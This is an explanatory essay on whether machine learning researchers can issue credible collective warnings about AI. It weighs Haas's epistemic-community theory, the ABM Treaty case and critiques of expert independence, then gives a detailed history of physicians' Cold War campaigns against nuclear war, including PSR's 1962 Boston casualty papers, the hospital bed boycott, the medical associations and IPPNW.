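# Can machine learning researchers act as a credible professional warning community?

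## What does it take for a profession's warning to influence policy?

A professional warning community is a group of people from one profession who use their professional knowledge to jointly warn the public or governments of a danger. Physicians formed one against nuclear war during the Cold War, and their campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Since 2023, machine learning researchers, the scientists and engineers who develop the methods behind modern AI, have issued many collective statements about AI (public texts signed by many people, such as open letters, petitions and declarations). Some signatories ask governments to regulate the most capable systems, and some warn that AI could lead to human extinction.

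Governments constantly consult experts and occasionally change course afterward, even though professional expertise covers only part of a policy decision. A physician knows how many burn patients a city's hospitals can treat, but whether to sign a missile treaty depends on what the adversary intends, what the country would give up by signing, and how much risk it will accept for the sake of its other aims. Similarly, a machine learning researcher may know a great deal about how a model fails in testing but have no special knowledge of export controls. Officials, unlike professionals, have a mandate to weigh such things.

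### Haas's theory of expert influence

The standard account comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on how expert knowledge affects cooperation between states. Haas pointed out that governing had become technical work: the US federal government employed about 124,000 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and about 238,000 in 1983. Officials increasingly had to decide things they did not understand. For the people they turned to, he used the term "epistemic community", meaning a network of professionals with recognised competence in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members may come from different disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists. They share four things:

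1. Principled beliefs, meaning values that give them a reason to act.
2. Causal beliefs about what produces the problem, from which they work out what each possible policy would lead to.
3. Notions of validity: criteria, internal to their field, for weighing evidence and settling disputes.
4. A common policy enterprise, meaning a set of problems to which they direct their professional skill because they think people will be better off for it.

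One of Haas's own examples is the scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer. They wanted to prevent the harm that extra ultraviolet light would do. They believed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone. They accepted atmospheric measurement and chemistry as the way to settle the question, and they wanted governments to control the gases.

Haas does not count a group as an epistemic community if it lacks one of these elements. Members of an interest group share values and a policy aim but not an understanding of causes, and they keep lobbying when the evidence contradicts their position, whereas members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs. That is a demanding standard, and it is hard to know in advance who would meet it. Members of a profession share knowledge and methods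 but lack common values on the issue at hand. Haas gives the example of economists, who are a profession, while Keynesians may be an epistemic community. By the same reasoning, machine learning researchers are a profession, and the people who sign a particular warning may or may not be an epistemic community within it.

How do such people come to affect policy? Haas named three dynamics: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalization.

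Uncertainty creates demand for expert advice. The results of officials' choices depend on what other states do, and officials can only partly estimate the consequences. They can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Often they do not notice how little they understand until a crisis disrupts their routines, and by then they may not even know which course serves their own political interests. Haas added that experts can cause such a shock themselves when a scientific finding or report reaches the news and alarms the public and officials together, which is what the signatories of a collective statement are usually trying to do.

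The experts then supply an interpretation. An official in this position has little use for raw data and needs an explanation of how the process works and what will follow from each course of action. Whoever provides that explanation decides what it includes. Experts narrow the list of options from which officials choose by explaining that some cannot work, and they can sometimes change an official's idea of what the country's interest is. Officials who accept the explanation use it in talks with other governments, whose officials may accept it too.

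Members of the community make the change last by taking posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view of the problem becomes part of the rules and procedures. Governments may then keep cooperating after the balance of power that first produced the agreement has shifted.

Haas reported that studies of scientists' effect on American policy and regulation had mostly found slight and short-lived influence. When the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps, politicians tend to decide on political grounds. John Ikenberry, a contributor to Haas's volume, found that expert agreement shaped the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War only in areas away from intense political conflict. Haas studied the political effects of agreed knowledge, not whether that knowledge was correct, and a community can agree on something false. So evidence about whether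 a warning influenced policy does not settle whether it was correct, and vice versa.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The best-known application of the theory concerns nuclear weapons. In Haas's volume, Emanuel Adler examined the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control and how that idea ended up in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

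An anti-ballistic missile shoots down incoming warheads. Arms-control experts argued that two rival nuclear powers are both safer if they leave their cities undefended, contrary to most people's first reaction, which is that a country should want as many of these missiles as it can afford. Their argument relied on strategic stability, a condition in which neither side would strike first even in a frightening crisis. If both sides keep their missiles in hardened silos and submarines, each can retaliate after any attack, so neither gains by attacking. If one side builds a defence, it could not stop a full-scale attack, but it might stop the weakened retaliation of an enemy that has already lost most of its missiles. The defended side would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis. The other side, knowing this, would have a reason to strike even sooner, and in the meantime to build more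 missiles.

Adler's history fits Haas's sequence closely. The uncertainty was extreme, since no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. Without experience to go on, leaders had the experts' models and abstract propositions, which carried scientific authority. American leaders came to expect what the models implied. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union, which had its own community of experts, and the two governments wrote them into a treaty that restricted each side to small defences at a few sites. The treaty lasted three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

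If this account is right, a few dozen theorists and scientists persuaded two hostile governments of something that ran against common sense. That would be about as much influence as any profession could hope for, which explains why later writers return to the case when they ask what AI researchers might achieve. For example, Haydn Belfield (2020) noted in *Activism by the AI Community* that sceptics doubted whether the experts on military AI were coherent enough to play the same role as the arms controllers.

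### Political convenience

However, both governments had other reasons to sign. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), an essay on why states limit weapons, distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. Scholars disagree about which aim makes sense because they disagree about what causes war. The agreements that succeeded served several aims at once, and the essay's main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A senator who cared nothing for stability theory could support the treaty as a step towards disarmament, and a hawk could support it as a way to restrain the Soviet Union. Because people could support the treaty for such different reasons, it is difficult to say how much the experts' theory influenced the outcome.

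Haas wrote that some leaders consult experts to justify a policy they already want, which also lets them spread the blame if it goes badly. They may also cite statistics to support waiting, and so leave the decision to their successors. He thought that experts consulted for these reasons can still move policy in a direction the leaders did not plan. That may be so, but an outside observer will see the same committee and the same report whether or not the experts changed the policy.

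Officials can consult selectively or, worse, misrepresent the advice they receive. *Advice and Dissent* (1974), by Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, described how officials publicly misrepresented confidential advice about Sentinel and Safeguard, the two missile-defence systems that the US government proposed in the late 1960s. Because the advice was confidential, outsiders could not easily check what officials said about it. The chapter's title, "Advising or Legitimizing?", is a question that applies to every expert panel since. A seat on a panel shows that officials found the expert useful, possibly as cover for a decision that the expert opposed.

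Researchers have ways to test whether experts influenced a policy or governments merely found their advice convenient, but they have not used them enough. The contributors to Haas's volume compared the same policymakers before and after they met the experts' ideas, and compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where none was. Mai'a Davis Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that the concept had hardly developed since 1992, and that most of the research looked narrowly at groups of scientists, one case at a time. Research based on single cases probably overstates the power of experts, because people write case studies about treaties that governments signed.

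### Access and the structure of the state

In *The Paradox of State Strength* (1995), Matthew Evangelista examined the Soviet side and found that the same kind of expert could succeed or fail depending on how the state worked. In the 1980s an international community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and strategic defences, even though the government controlled every contact. Evangelista's archival notes include an earlier example of this control. In January 1960 Joseph Rotblat of Pugwash, a series of conferences where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control, proposed a meeting in Geneva to help resolve technical disagreements in the official test-ban talks. The president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences asked the Communist Party's Central Committee for permission to send a delegation, and the papers were placed in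 the file of the party Secretariat's session of 23 February.

Soviet scientists had little freedom, and needed the Secretariat's attention even to attend a conference. But a state this centralised can also act on what its leaders come to believe, so an adviser who convinced a handful of people at the top had done most of what was needed to change policy. After the political system opened up in 1989, supporters of disarmament could promote their policies with far fewer constraints, but they had less success in getting the government to carry them out.

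Evangelista's paradox suggests that the hearing a warning gets is a poor measure of its influence. In an open political system, experts can publish, testify and lobby freely, but so can everyone who disagrees with them. Evangelista also noted that the disarmament supporters influenced Soviet debates on conventional forces and on broad ideas such as "common security", where scientists had no obvious technical advantage. This fits poorly with Haas's account, since it suggests that some of their influence came from something other than specialist knowledge, plausibly personal trust or good timing.

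### Money and independence

Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, takes a more hostile view of the arms controllers in *Strange Stability* (2025). He argues that they were never the independent restraint on the military that they appeared to be. He set out the case in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025).

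Wilson found that American strategists were talking about protecting their retaliatory weapons before they talked about strategic stability, whereas on Haas's model the theory should come before the policy. The theory was thus partly a justification for something they already favoured. It was also very adaptable. In describing Wilson's earlier research, the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science traces "stability" to classical dynamics, economics and cybernetics, and notes that several versions circulated before the economist Thomas Schelling's prevailed. According to Wilson, strategists throughout the Cold War applied the concept flexibly and at times inconsistently, often to defend policies they preferred for other reasons.

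Wilson argues that the other reasons were institutional and financial. The advisers represented organisations in the national security state, including very successful weapons contractors, and they always recommended more research and development, whatever else they recommended. He calls them "R&D elites". They worked hard to argue that disarmament was utopian because nobody could verify it and the first country to rearm would gain a dangerous advantage. Wilson's point is that this argument, whether or not it was right, was very convenient for the laboratories and companies the advisers represented.

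*Strange Stability* (J. Nathan Matias, 2026), an essay on what Wilson's book might teach people who work on technology policy, retells the story of Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, physicists who became famous for a *Scientific American* article against missile defence. By Wilson's account, the draft they submitted supported missile defence, and the magazine's editors guided them towards opposing it. Both men held contracts with weapons makers at the time. Later scientists who took the pair as a model of the public-interest expert did not know this.

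This charge seems to damage the reputation of the treaty's supporters more than the treaty itself. By opposing the deployment of a missile-defence system, the advisers did act against the part of the industry that would have won the production contracts. Wilson, quoted by Matias, calls their position the "doctrine of development without deployment", and the treaty fits that description rather well, since it limited what the two countries could build but left plenty of research to do. Wilson and Adler can therefore agree about much of what happened while disagreeing about why. The charge is more serious on disarmament, where the experts' judgment matched their employers' interest and the conflict was hidden, so the officials who relied on the advice could not allow for it. Wilson adds that some of the scientists served these interests without realising it, so their sincerity does not clear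 them of the charge.

Wilson draws only a cautious parallel with the present, telling the Harvard Gazette he has a hunch that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential R&D elites. Matias goes further and suspects that well-funded people who warn of future AI catastrophes are trying to recreate something like the military-industrial complex, though he gives no evidence about any particular signatory. He acknowledges that his own camp, which wants paid independent evaluators for AI, is making a financial argument too. If every expert has a stake, identifying one is little help in judging whose advice to trust. It is more useful to ask who pays the expert, whether the audience knows, and whether following the advice would leave the payer worse off.

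### AI researchers as experts and as workers

Belfield, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, applied this literature to AI in a survey of activism from 2013 to 2019. He used Cross's five conditions under which an epistemic community tends to persuade: the issue is uncertain and prominent; the experts have access to decision-makers and understand them; the field has respected quantitative data and norms that suit the institutions involved; the experts arrive early, or work on technical stages of the policy process, before positions harden; and they are credible and more united than their opponents. Belfield judged that all five broadly held for AI, but he expected the opportunity for influence to shrink as the subject lost its novelty and became entangled with party politics.

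Belfield then added bargaining power, a source of influence that Haas's theory leaves out. In the labour economics he drew on, this is the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree, and to bear one's own. Most people who work on AI are employees, and in the 2010s they were in short supply. Estimates of their number worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. An AI company could not easily replace a researcher who left or refused a task, and the large consumer-facing firms also had to worry about their public image. But few technology workers belonged to a union, and non-disclosure agreements kept many from speaking even after they had left.

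His clearest example is Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme for which Google supplied AI. Google's part became public in March 2018. In April about 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, and in June Google announced it would not renew the contract. Staff at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce wrote similar letters in 2018, several of them about work for US immigration and border agencies, but none led to as clear a result.

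Labour pressure differs from the other ways experts influence policy because it can work even if no one in government believes them. Google's decision did not require any general or senator to accept a claim about the dangers of military AI. When experts give advice, an official has usually asked for it, and the advice works only if she believes it. When they advocate, they press for a particular policy without being asked, addressing the public as much as officials, so they need attention as well as belief. Workers who threaten to stop working need neither, because an employer who thinks they are entirely wrong may still give in to avoid the expense of losing them. However, they can usually influence only their own employer, and another company may take the contract.

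Belfield's evidence is only suggestive. He chose his three areas of activism partly because they had succeeded, he inferred influence mainly from the order of events, and he belonged to the community he was describing. His "AI community" includes not only researchers but also campaigners and non-profit staff, whom Haas would have classed with interest groups and social movements. He was rightly unsure about the future. Universities were training many more machine learning students, and newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might share fewer of the old norms. He did not consider that AI systems might take over some of the research work, which would weaken researchers' bargaining position faster than the growing number of graduates would.

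Belfield's argument and Wilson's are also in tension. An employee whose resignation would hurt an AI company draws a salary from it and often owns shares in it. An academic with no such ties can speak more freely but has less labour to withhold from the company. Few people will have both advantages, so a community that wants both needs company employees and independent academics.

### Five tests

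Five questions drawn from the theory and its critics apply to any professional warning, whether from physicians or AI researchers.

1. Relevant knowledge. Does the profession's expertise cover the danger itself, or only something near it? Forecasts are the hard case. Matias cites a naval officer's observation that nuclear experts gained unusual influence because the weapons were so rarely used, which left officials dependent on speculation. Warnings about AI systems that nobody has built yet raise the same difficulty.

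2. Agreement. Do members of the profession agree on the causes of the danger, on what would count as evidence and on what to do? Several hundred signatures prove that several hundred people agree. Only surveys of the wider field can show whether the signatories speak for it, and officials who see experts divided tend to fall back on politics.

3. Independence. Who pays the people giving the warning, do they disclose it, and would their proposal cost the payer anything? A financial interest does not make a warning false. It does mean that listeners need some other reason to believe it, such as evidence they can check.

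4. Organisation. Can the group reach the people who decide, and keep at it after the news coverage ends? Haas stressed the informal networks and institutional posts that hold a community together, and Belfield pointed to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that coordinated several of the early open letters on AI. What counts as good organisation will differ between a state with one door and a state with hundreds.

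5. Traceable effect. Did anyone with power do something different because of the warning? Process tracing, the usual method here, means following documents, dates and decisions from the supposed cause to the outcome. A researcher would want to know what the officials intended beforehand, whether they took up the experts' reasoning or only their names, and what governments did where no such warning reached them. Invitations and quotations in speeches are evidence of access, and the misuse of advice on Sentinel and Safeguard is a reminder of how little access can be worth.

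## How did physicians make nuclear war a medical question?

The doctors who began the best-known professional warning of the Cold War at first knew next to nothing about atomic weapons or radiation biology, as one of them, the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown, admits in his memoir, *Prescription For Survival*. In March 1961 Lown went reluctantly, with his research fellow Sidney Alexander, to a talk at a private house in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The speaker was Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on disarmament. Within days the two doctors and a few colleagues were meeting at Lown's home, and the group took the name Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR).

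Much of the profession thought doctors should leave the subject alone. Alexander (2013), in *The origins of Physicians for Social Responsibility*, recalls the usual objections that nuclear weapons were a political matter and that doctors had no expertise in them. These objections were reasonable, since a cardiologist has no special insight into Soviet intentions.

PSR looked for the part of nuclear war in which doctors were the experts. A doctor who has treated severe burns knows how much nursing and plasma one patient needs, and for how long. The group searched the literature, found no satisfactory account of what would happen to the injured if a hydrogen bomb exploded over a large city, and decided to write one.

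### A thermonuclear attack on Boston

About a dozen doctors and scientists worked on four papers about a nuclear attack on Massachusetts. Lown took the manuscripts to Joseph Garland, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who turned him down immediately because he thought the subject was political. Garland joked that the journal's owner, the Massachusetts Medical Society, would fire him. He changed his mind after reading the papers over the weekend, then overcame strong opposition from his editorial board. The journal published the series on 31 May 1962.

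The physicians simplified an attack scenario that a congressional subcommittee had considered likely, so an official who thought the bombs too large would have had to argue with Congress. Of the two accounts of the numbers, Miller (2018), in *Chain Reactions*, a history in Harvard Medical School's magazine, quotes the papers directly, while Lown recounted the numbers more than forty years later.

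| | Miller | Lown |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 20 megatons on Boston, 8 on an air base at Bedford | Ten weapons on Massachusetts, 56 megatons in all |
| People in the Boston area | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 2,875,000 |
| Deaths | About 2 million | 1 million at once, 1 million from fatal injuries |
| Other injured people | About 1 million | 500,000 |

Lown's and Miller's accounts differ less than they appear to. Lown seems to have counted every weapon aimed at the state, and Miller only those that mattered most to Boston. Lown's two groups of deaths add up to Miller's total, and in both accounts most people in the area die.

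The 20-megaton bomb would have had about 1,600 times the power of the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Within 4 miles it would have demolished reinforced concrete and deep blast shelters, along with most of the area's hospitals. Many doctors would have died because they worked near the centre. Twenty years later, *The Family Physician and Nuclear War* (1982) likewise said that physicians across the country tend to live and work in the prime target areas.

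The physicians then counted the doctors who would be left. Greater Boston had about 6,500, and they estimated that 10 percent would be alive, uninjured and able to work, which gives 650. They put the ratio at about 1,700 acutely injured people for each working doctor, or some 1.1 million patients. Suppose that a doctor spends only ten minutes on each patient, for both diagnosis and treatment, and works twenty hours a day. She sees six patients an hour and 120 a day, so seeing all of hers once takes

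1,700 ÷ 120 ≈ 14 days.

Lown gives a range of eight to fourteen days but does not explain the lower figure, which would imply about 1,000 patients per doctor. Most of the fatally injured would never see a doctor, even for pain relief.

The bombing of Hiroshima gives the 10 percent estimate some support. *Nuclear Weapons* (Forrow, Sidel and Slutzman, 2007) reports that 270 of the city's 298 physicians died or were injured, which left about 9 percent unhurt. This is one of the most quoted figures in the medical case against nuclear war, and people sometimes exaggerate it. The American Academy of Family Physicians article *Health Professionals Speak Out against the New Nuclear Arms Race* says that 90 percent of Hiroshima's health professionals died instantly, although the original count includes the injured.

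The conclusion depends less on the number of surviving doctors than one might expect, because the lack of equipment and supplies would have defeated them even if all 6,500 had survived unhurt. Each would have had about 170 patients and could have seen them all within a day and a half at ten minutes each, but ten minutes is not enough to treat a third-degree burn. The 1962 scenario also left the doctors without X-rays, laboratories, blood, plasma, oxygen or beds, and they could expect no outside help because other cities would be in the same condition.

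The size of the attack matters much more. If one bomb hit one city, hospitals elsewhere would still be working. Lown later co-founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), and participants at its first congress conceded that a country might partly cope with a single bomb, though its care would fall far below normal standards. The stronger claim, that medicine would have nothing to offer, applies to an attack on many cities at once. Medical training doesn't help physicians judge whether an enemy would launch such an attack.

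The second paper, by Victor Sidel, Jack Geiger and Lown, considered the decisions surviving doctors would have to make. They would need to choose between saving a few people and easing the pain of many, and they would face demands for euthanasia on a scale no doctor had experienced. The paper said the profession's codes of ethics would be little help. These passages probably did as much as the casualty estimates to persuade medical readers, because a doctor can imagine refusing morphine to a dying patient more easily than she can imagine two million deaths.

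### From arithmetic to prevention

The physicians ended by calling on their profession to explore "a new area of preventive medicine, the prevention of thermonuclear war". They reached that conclusion in several steps, which draw on more than one kind of knowledge.

1. An enemy attacks with many large weapons. This is a military judgment, which the physicians borrowed from Congress.
2. The attack kills and injures about so many people. Physics gives the blast, heat and fallout. Medicine, with the records from Japan, gives the injuries.
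3. The surviving doctors cannot treat the injured. This is the physicians' own contribution, and nobody was better placed to make it.
4. Since no treatment exists, only prevention can save lives. Doctors reason this way about many diseases.
5. Governments should therefore prevent nuclear war by limiting or abolishing the weapons. This is policy.

The argument stops being medical between steps 4 and 5. Doctors know that clean water prevents cholera, but nobody had comparable knowledge about how to prevent war. A general who believed in deterrence could accept every figure in the 1962 papers and still conclude that the country needed more missiles, because he thought the fear of such casualties kept the Soviet Union from attacking. To answer him, the physicians would have needed a theory of what causes wars, and they were in no better position than he was to supply one.

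The medical argument could rule out a policy option. In the early 1960s many Americans were building fallout shelters, and the government did not discourage them. The 1962 papers estimated that people in shelters within 15 miles of the explosion would probably die anyway, crushed or asphyxiated as fires consumed the oxygen. That estimate bears directly on whether to build shelters in a city, and it requires no opinion on disarmament. It fits Haas's description of how experts narrow the options officials choose from.

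PSR's statement of purpose, which Alexander quotes, described two roles for a physician. As a scientist, he studies the medical consequences of nuclear war and shares what he knows with the public. As a clinician, he often has to act on incomplete data, so he is "an active participant, not only an impartial supplier of information". PSR also promised in the statement to support programmes of disarmament. The comparison with a clinician is only partly apt, because a surgeon who acts on incomplete data relies on long experience with similar patients, and no one had experience with nuclear wars.

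Paula Michaels, a historian at Monash University whom Miller interviewed, thinks the separation of medicine from politics is a myth. In her view, asking whether shelters would save anyone or how many doctors would survive is a political act, and so is not asking. She is right that choosing the question is political. But the answer can be correct or incorrect whatever the motive for asking, and the physicians' authority depended on answering correctly.

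The press covered the work extensively, and military personnel sent nearly six hundred requests for reprints. The Pentagon also asked the group about becoming consultants. Lown writes that they declined because their work would have been classified. They therefore avoided the problem faced by the missile-defence advisers whose confidential advice officials later misrepresented. Lown also thought the findings were confirmed because the Pentagon didn't rebut them, but this is weak evidence, since officials had other reasons to avoid a public argument about the number of dead.

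### The revival

PSR grew to several hundred members, but by the late 1960s the Vietnam War and domestic causes had drawn many of them away. One physician, Richard Feinbloom, kept the organisation in existence on paper. Helen Caldicott, a physician and campaigner, led its revival from 1978 with old and new members. Leaning (1991), writing as editor of PSR's journal, attributed the public's renewed fear to the war in Afghanistan, rapidly rising spending on weapons and a change in American strategy towards seeking superiority in arms.

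The revived PSR took the 1962 method to the public, mainly through symposiums at which doctors described what a nuclear attack would do to the audience's city. Lown says the Boston study served as a template for cities around the world. It was easy to adapt because a doctor elsewhere could replace Boston's hospitals with local ones and leave the rest of the argument unchanged.

At Harvard in February 1980, about 700 doctors and students heard Howard Hiatt, dean of the School of Public Health, describe a 20-megaton explosion over Boston. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Experts Urge Nuclear Weapon Control*, he said that more than two million people would die instantly and at least five million from injuries and radiation, with one doctor for every 17,000 people who needed care. Because this method relies on arithmetic, people can check it. The ratio is ten times the 1962 figure, and seven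 million deaths would exceed the population of Massachusetts at the time. The student reporter may have misreported the numbers, or Hiatt may have included a much larger area.

The meeting also shows how easily a symposium could mix medicine with politics. The chemist George Kistiakowsky told the audience that American militarism had made war more likely. Speakers called for ratification of the SALT II arms treaty and for a popular movement like the one against the Vietnam War.

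### Counting burn beds

Speakers at these meetings often compared the estimated number of severe burns from a single bomb with the number of specialised burn beds in the entire United States. The country had a few thousand of these beds at most.

Burns suit this argument better than other injuries do because a nuclear explosion causes them in enormous numbers, and treating even one severe case takes a large share of a hospital's resources. IPPNW's *Proceedings of the First Congress* (1981) used Britain's experience of the wartime bombing of London to estimate that 34,000 severely burned people would need 8,000 tons of supplies and 170,000 staff, or nearly a quarter of a ton of supplies and five staff per patient. It also estimated that a one-megaton explosion over an industrial city of about four million people would injure 400,000 to 600,000 of them, and it expected burns and radiation injuries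 to strain hospitals most.

The comparison is also easier to check than an estimate of deaths, which depends on models that few people can evaluate. Anyone can call a hospital and ask how many burn beds it has, so listeners do not need to trust the speaker's politics. The casualty estimate does not need to be very precise, because no plausible error in it would bring the number of patients close to the number of beds.

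This argument has a limit, because someone who hears that there are too few burn beds might reply that the government should build more. The physicians answered by pointing to the cost per patient. A country that trained enough staff for one burning city would need to do the same for dozens, and the bombs would destroy many of the new burn units too. At their first congress, the physicians estimated that an all-out war in the mid-1980s would kill 80 percent of physicians, destroy 80 percent of hospital beds and leave more than 60 million people injured.

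### The hospitals and the Pentagon

The Pentagon asked civilian hospitals, through its Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System, to promise beds for soldiers wounded in a future war overseas. The military had 18,000 beds of its own and wanted 50,000 more. PSR acted on its argument by urging hospitals to refuse.

Officials said the plan was for conventional war. PSR did not believe them, and the two sides published opposing statements in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 1982. *This Date in UCSF History* (1982), a report in Synapse, the student newspaper of the University of California, San Francisco, summarised the exchange. PSR counted 112,000 beds already available to the military, including those in veterans' hospitals. With the 50,000 civilian beds, the total would exceed the 153,000 casualties of fifteen years in Vietnam. PSR also quoted government advisers as saying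 that battlefield nuclear weapons would probably be used if the United States were losing a conventional war. J. F. Beary, the Pentagon's health official, replied that conventional and nuclear war both cause blast and burn injuries, but added that it would be "absurd" to rule out nuclear use while the weapons existed.

The University of California and San Francisco General refused to adopt the plan, as did Cambridge City Hospital in Massachusetts. In *Hospital Rejects War Injury Plan*, a Harvard Crimson report, Baughman (1981) found mixed reasons for the Cambridge decision. One member of the planning board said that taking part could look pro-nuclear. Another cited the hospital's small size and a wish not to offend people who might think the decision unpatriotic. But Brigham and Women's Hospital, where Lown worked, pledged 50 beds, and two other Harvard hospitals made unofficial commitments.

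Nationally, the boycott was far from complete. By Beary's count, 433 hospitals had committed nearly 36,000 beds, about 72 percent of what the Pentagon wanted. The plan also had critics independent of PSR. GAO's *Implementation of a Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System Should Be Suspended* (1979), a report by Congress's auditor, had found basic problems with the study behind the plan before any of the boycotting hospitals declined.

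The refusal rested on a weaker argument than the 1962 papers did. Doctors could not help the victims of an all-out nuclear attack, but they could help soldiers flown home from a conventional war. To justify refusing, PSR had to claim that such a war would probably become nuclear, or that preparing for casualties made leaders more willing to fight. Both may be true, but neither is a medical claim. The Association of the United States Army replied in *Doctors Obstructing Plans for Combat Medical Care* (1982) that thousands of wounded soldiers might die untreated without a plan ready in advance.

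The boycott resembles the protest at Google over Project Maven more than expert advice, because hospitals withheld something the Pentagon wanted and didn't need to persuade anyone there. But unlike Google's engineers, who were refusing to build a tool, the doctors were refusing in advance to make room for patients. That was awkward for a profession whose authority comes from its duty to treat whoever is hurt.

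### The medical associations

PSR's members had chosen to join, so their number could not show what the profession as a whole believed. By the early 1980s D Magazine, a Dallas monthly, put the membership at more than 30,000 doctors and medical students, though three local members said few Dallas doctors took part. The established medical associations were better evidence of the profession's views because they spoke for doctors who had joined for other reasons.

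Medical associations quickly came to agree with PSR. The American Medical Association, which Alexander remembered as preoccupied in 1961 with resisting "socialized" medicine, adopted a resolution on nuclear war in 1981. The American College of Physicians (1982), which represents specialists in internal medicine, declared that no adequate medical preparation for nuclear war was possible and that prevention was the only reasonable response. It also urged disarmament talks. The Washington State Medical Association's *Nuclear War/Weapons*, a policy dating from 1983, has nearly the same wording and rejects activities that imply nuclear war is survivable. PSR's argument, including its conclusion, had become standard medical policy, although delegates and boards voted for these texts and nobody polled the members.

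The positions also lasted. The American Medical Association's draft resolution *AMA Supports a Strategy for Eliminating Nuclear Weapons* (2024) cites existing policies that oppose nuclear war and support eliminating the weapons.

Conservative medical bodies accepted nuclear war as a medical question in 1981, after resisting the idea in 1961. *Medical profession and nuclear war*, a social history published in the American Medical Association's journal, links doctors' opposition to nuclear war with the return of civil defence planning, which assigned work to doctors. It was harder to dismiss the subject as political when the government was asking doctors to prepare for it. The history also found that professionalism limited how far activism could go, partly because organised medicine had ties to government and partly because doctors felt a tension between science and politics.

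The British Medical Association (BMA) went further than the American bodies by examining the government's numbers. In 1981, its annual meeting voted for an inquiry into the medical effects of nuclear weapons and the value of civil defence. Sir John Stallworthy led the inquiry and invited anyone to submit evidence, according to *Papers concerning BMA Board of Science and Education Reports*, a catalogue entry from Wellcome Collection, a London medical history library. Many who submitted evidence were antinuclear campaigners.

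The panel reported in early 1983 after eighteen months. It found that casualty estimates from the Home Office, the ministry in charge of civil defence, were far lower than most others, including those of the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The Wellcome Collection records that the panel expected two to three million deaths from burns. The panel concluded that an attack would overwhelm the National Health Service and that no civil defence procedure could deal with the result. The BMA insisted that its account was scientific and that it took no political view on disarmament.

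In a written parliamentary answer on 9 March 1983, the health minister Kenneth Clarke disputed this on the government's behalf, saying that the report's conclusions rested largely on opinion about political and defence issues, in particular the likely scale of an attack (Hansard, 1983). Doctors have no special authority on that question, but the objection applied equally to the Home Office, which also had to assume some scale of attack. Nor did Clarke's objection address the part of the report that was within the doctors' competence, which was how many people would suffer burns from a given number of bombs of a given size, and how many of them hospitals could treat. On that part, a panel of doctors that had eighteen months to study the evidence deserves more trust than a minister's short reply.

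By April 1985, the BMA had examined projections from Scientists Against Nuclear Arms, a campaigning group, and judged them more realistic than the Home Office's (Hansard, 1985). A Home Office minister replied that the group's figures came from American casualty models. The BMA may well have been right about the models, but it was now backing a campaigning group's figures over the government's, which made it harder for officials to accept its claim to have no political view.

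### One subject, two blocs

If an American association alone said that nuclear war had no treatment, a Soviet official could welcome the statement as criticism of the United States, so Lown wanted doctors from both sides to say it together. He already knew Yevgeny Chazov, the leading Soviet cardiologist, from professional work on heart disease. Chazov was also physician to the leaders in the Kremlin, and Lown noticed that this put him one person away from the head of the Soviet Communist Party. Few contacts could have been more useful in a state as centralised as the one Evangelista studied.

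Their letters led to a meeting of six Soviet and American physicians in Geneva in December 1980, where they founded IPPNW. The Nobel Foundation's *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1986) lists the four points on which they agreed:

1. IPPNW would restrict itself to nuclear war.
2. Its physicians would work to prevent nuclear war as part of their professional commitment to protect life and health.
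3. It would include doctors from East and West and circulate the same factual information everywhere.
4. It might advocate steps to prevent nuclear war but would take no position on the specific policies of any government.

The Nobel record contains no explanation of why the doctors kept to one subject, but two reasons seem likely. American and Soviet doctors agreed about burns but disagreed about Afghanistan, human rights and most other things, and any of those subjects could have ended the partnership at its first meeting. Keeping to one subject also kept the doctors close to the medical knowledge that gave people a reason to listen to them, since someone who accepts a physician's account of radiation sickness has no particular reason to accept her views on trade or elections.

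The rule against judging particular governments protected the Soviet members, who could not safely criticise their own. It also meant that the organisation could not say one side's policies were worse, and critics in the West accused it of being pro-Soviet. The rule did not bind Lown in private, and he later raised the exile of the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov with Mikhail Gorbachev.

In March 1981, 73 physicians from 12 countries met at Airlie, Virginia, for the first congress. They gave four reasons why doctors could be effective: their commitment to protecting life, their special knowledge of medical care after an attack, their habit of working across borders, and their role as educators. Only the second reason, knowledge of medical care, is a claim to expertise. The others are reasons why people might listen to doctors or why doctors might feel obliged to speak.

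Even at this meeting the participants found it hard to stay within their subject. In a section on the economic costs of the arms race, they admitted that such matters range "beyond the special expertise of physicians" but discussed them anyway, because military spending diverts money from health. In another section they argued that war is not an inevitable result of human nature. Their preamble called for the elimination of all nuclear weapons, which was consistent with the Geneva rules only because it singled out no government. The doctors were well qualified to estimate casualties, but their remarks on the causes of war were well outside their competence.

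The promise to circulate the same information on both sides was tested early, in June 1982, when Soviet national television broadcast a discussion among IPPNW doctors about the medical consequences of nuclear war. According to IPPNW's *Studies, reports, other print resources (chronological)*, the discussion aired in full to millions of viewers, and American networks refused to show it. Soviet citizens heard from both Soviet and American doctors that medicine could not help them after a nuclear war.

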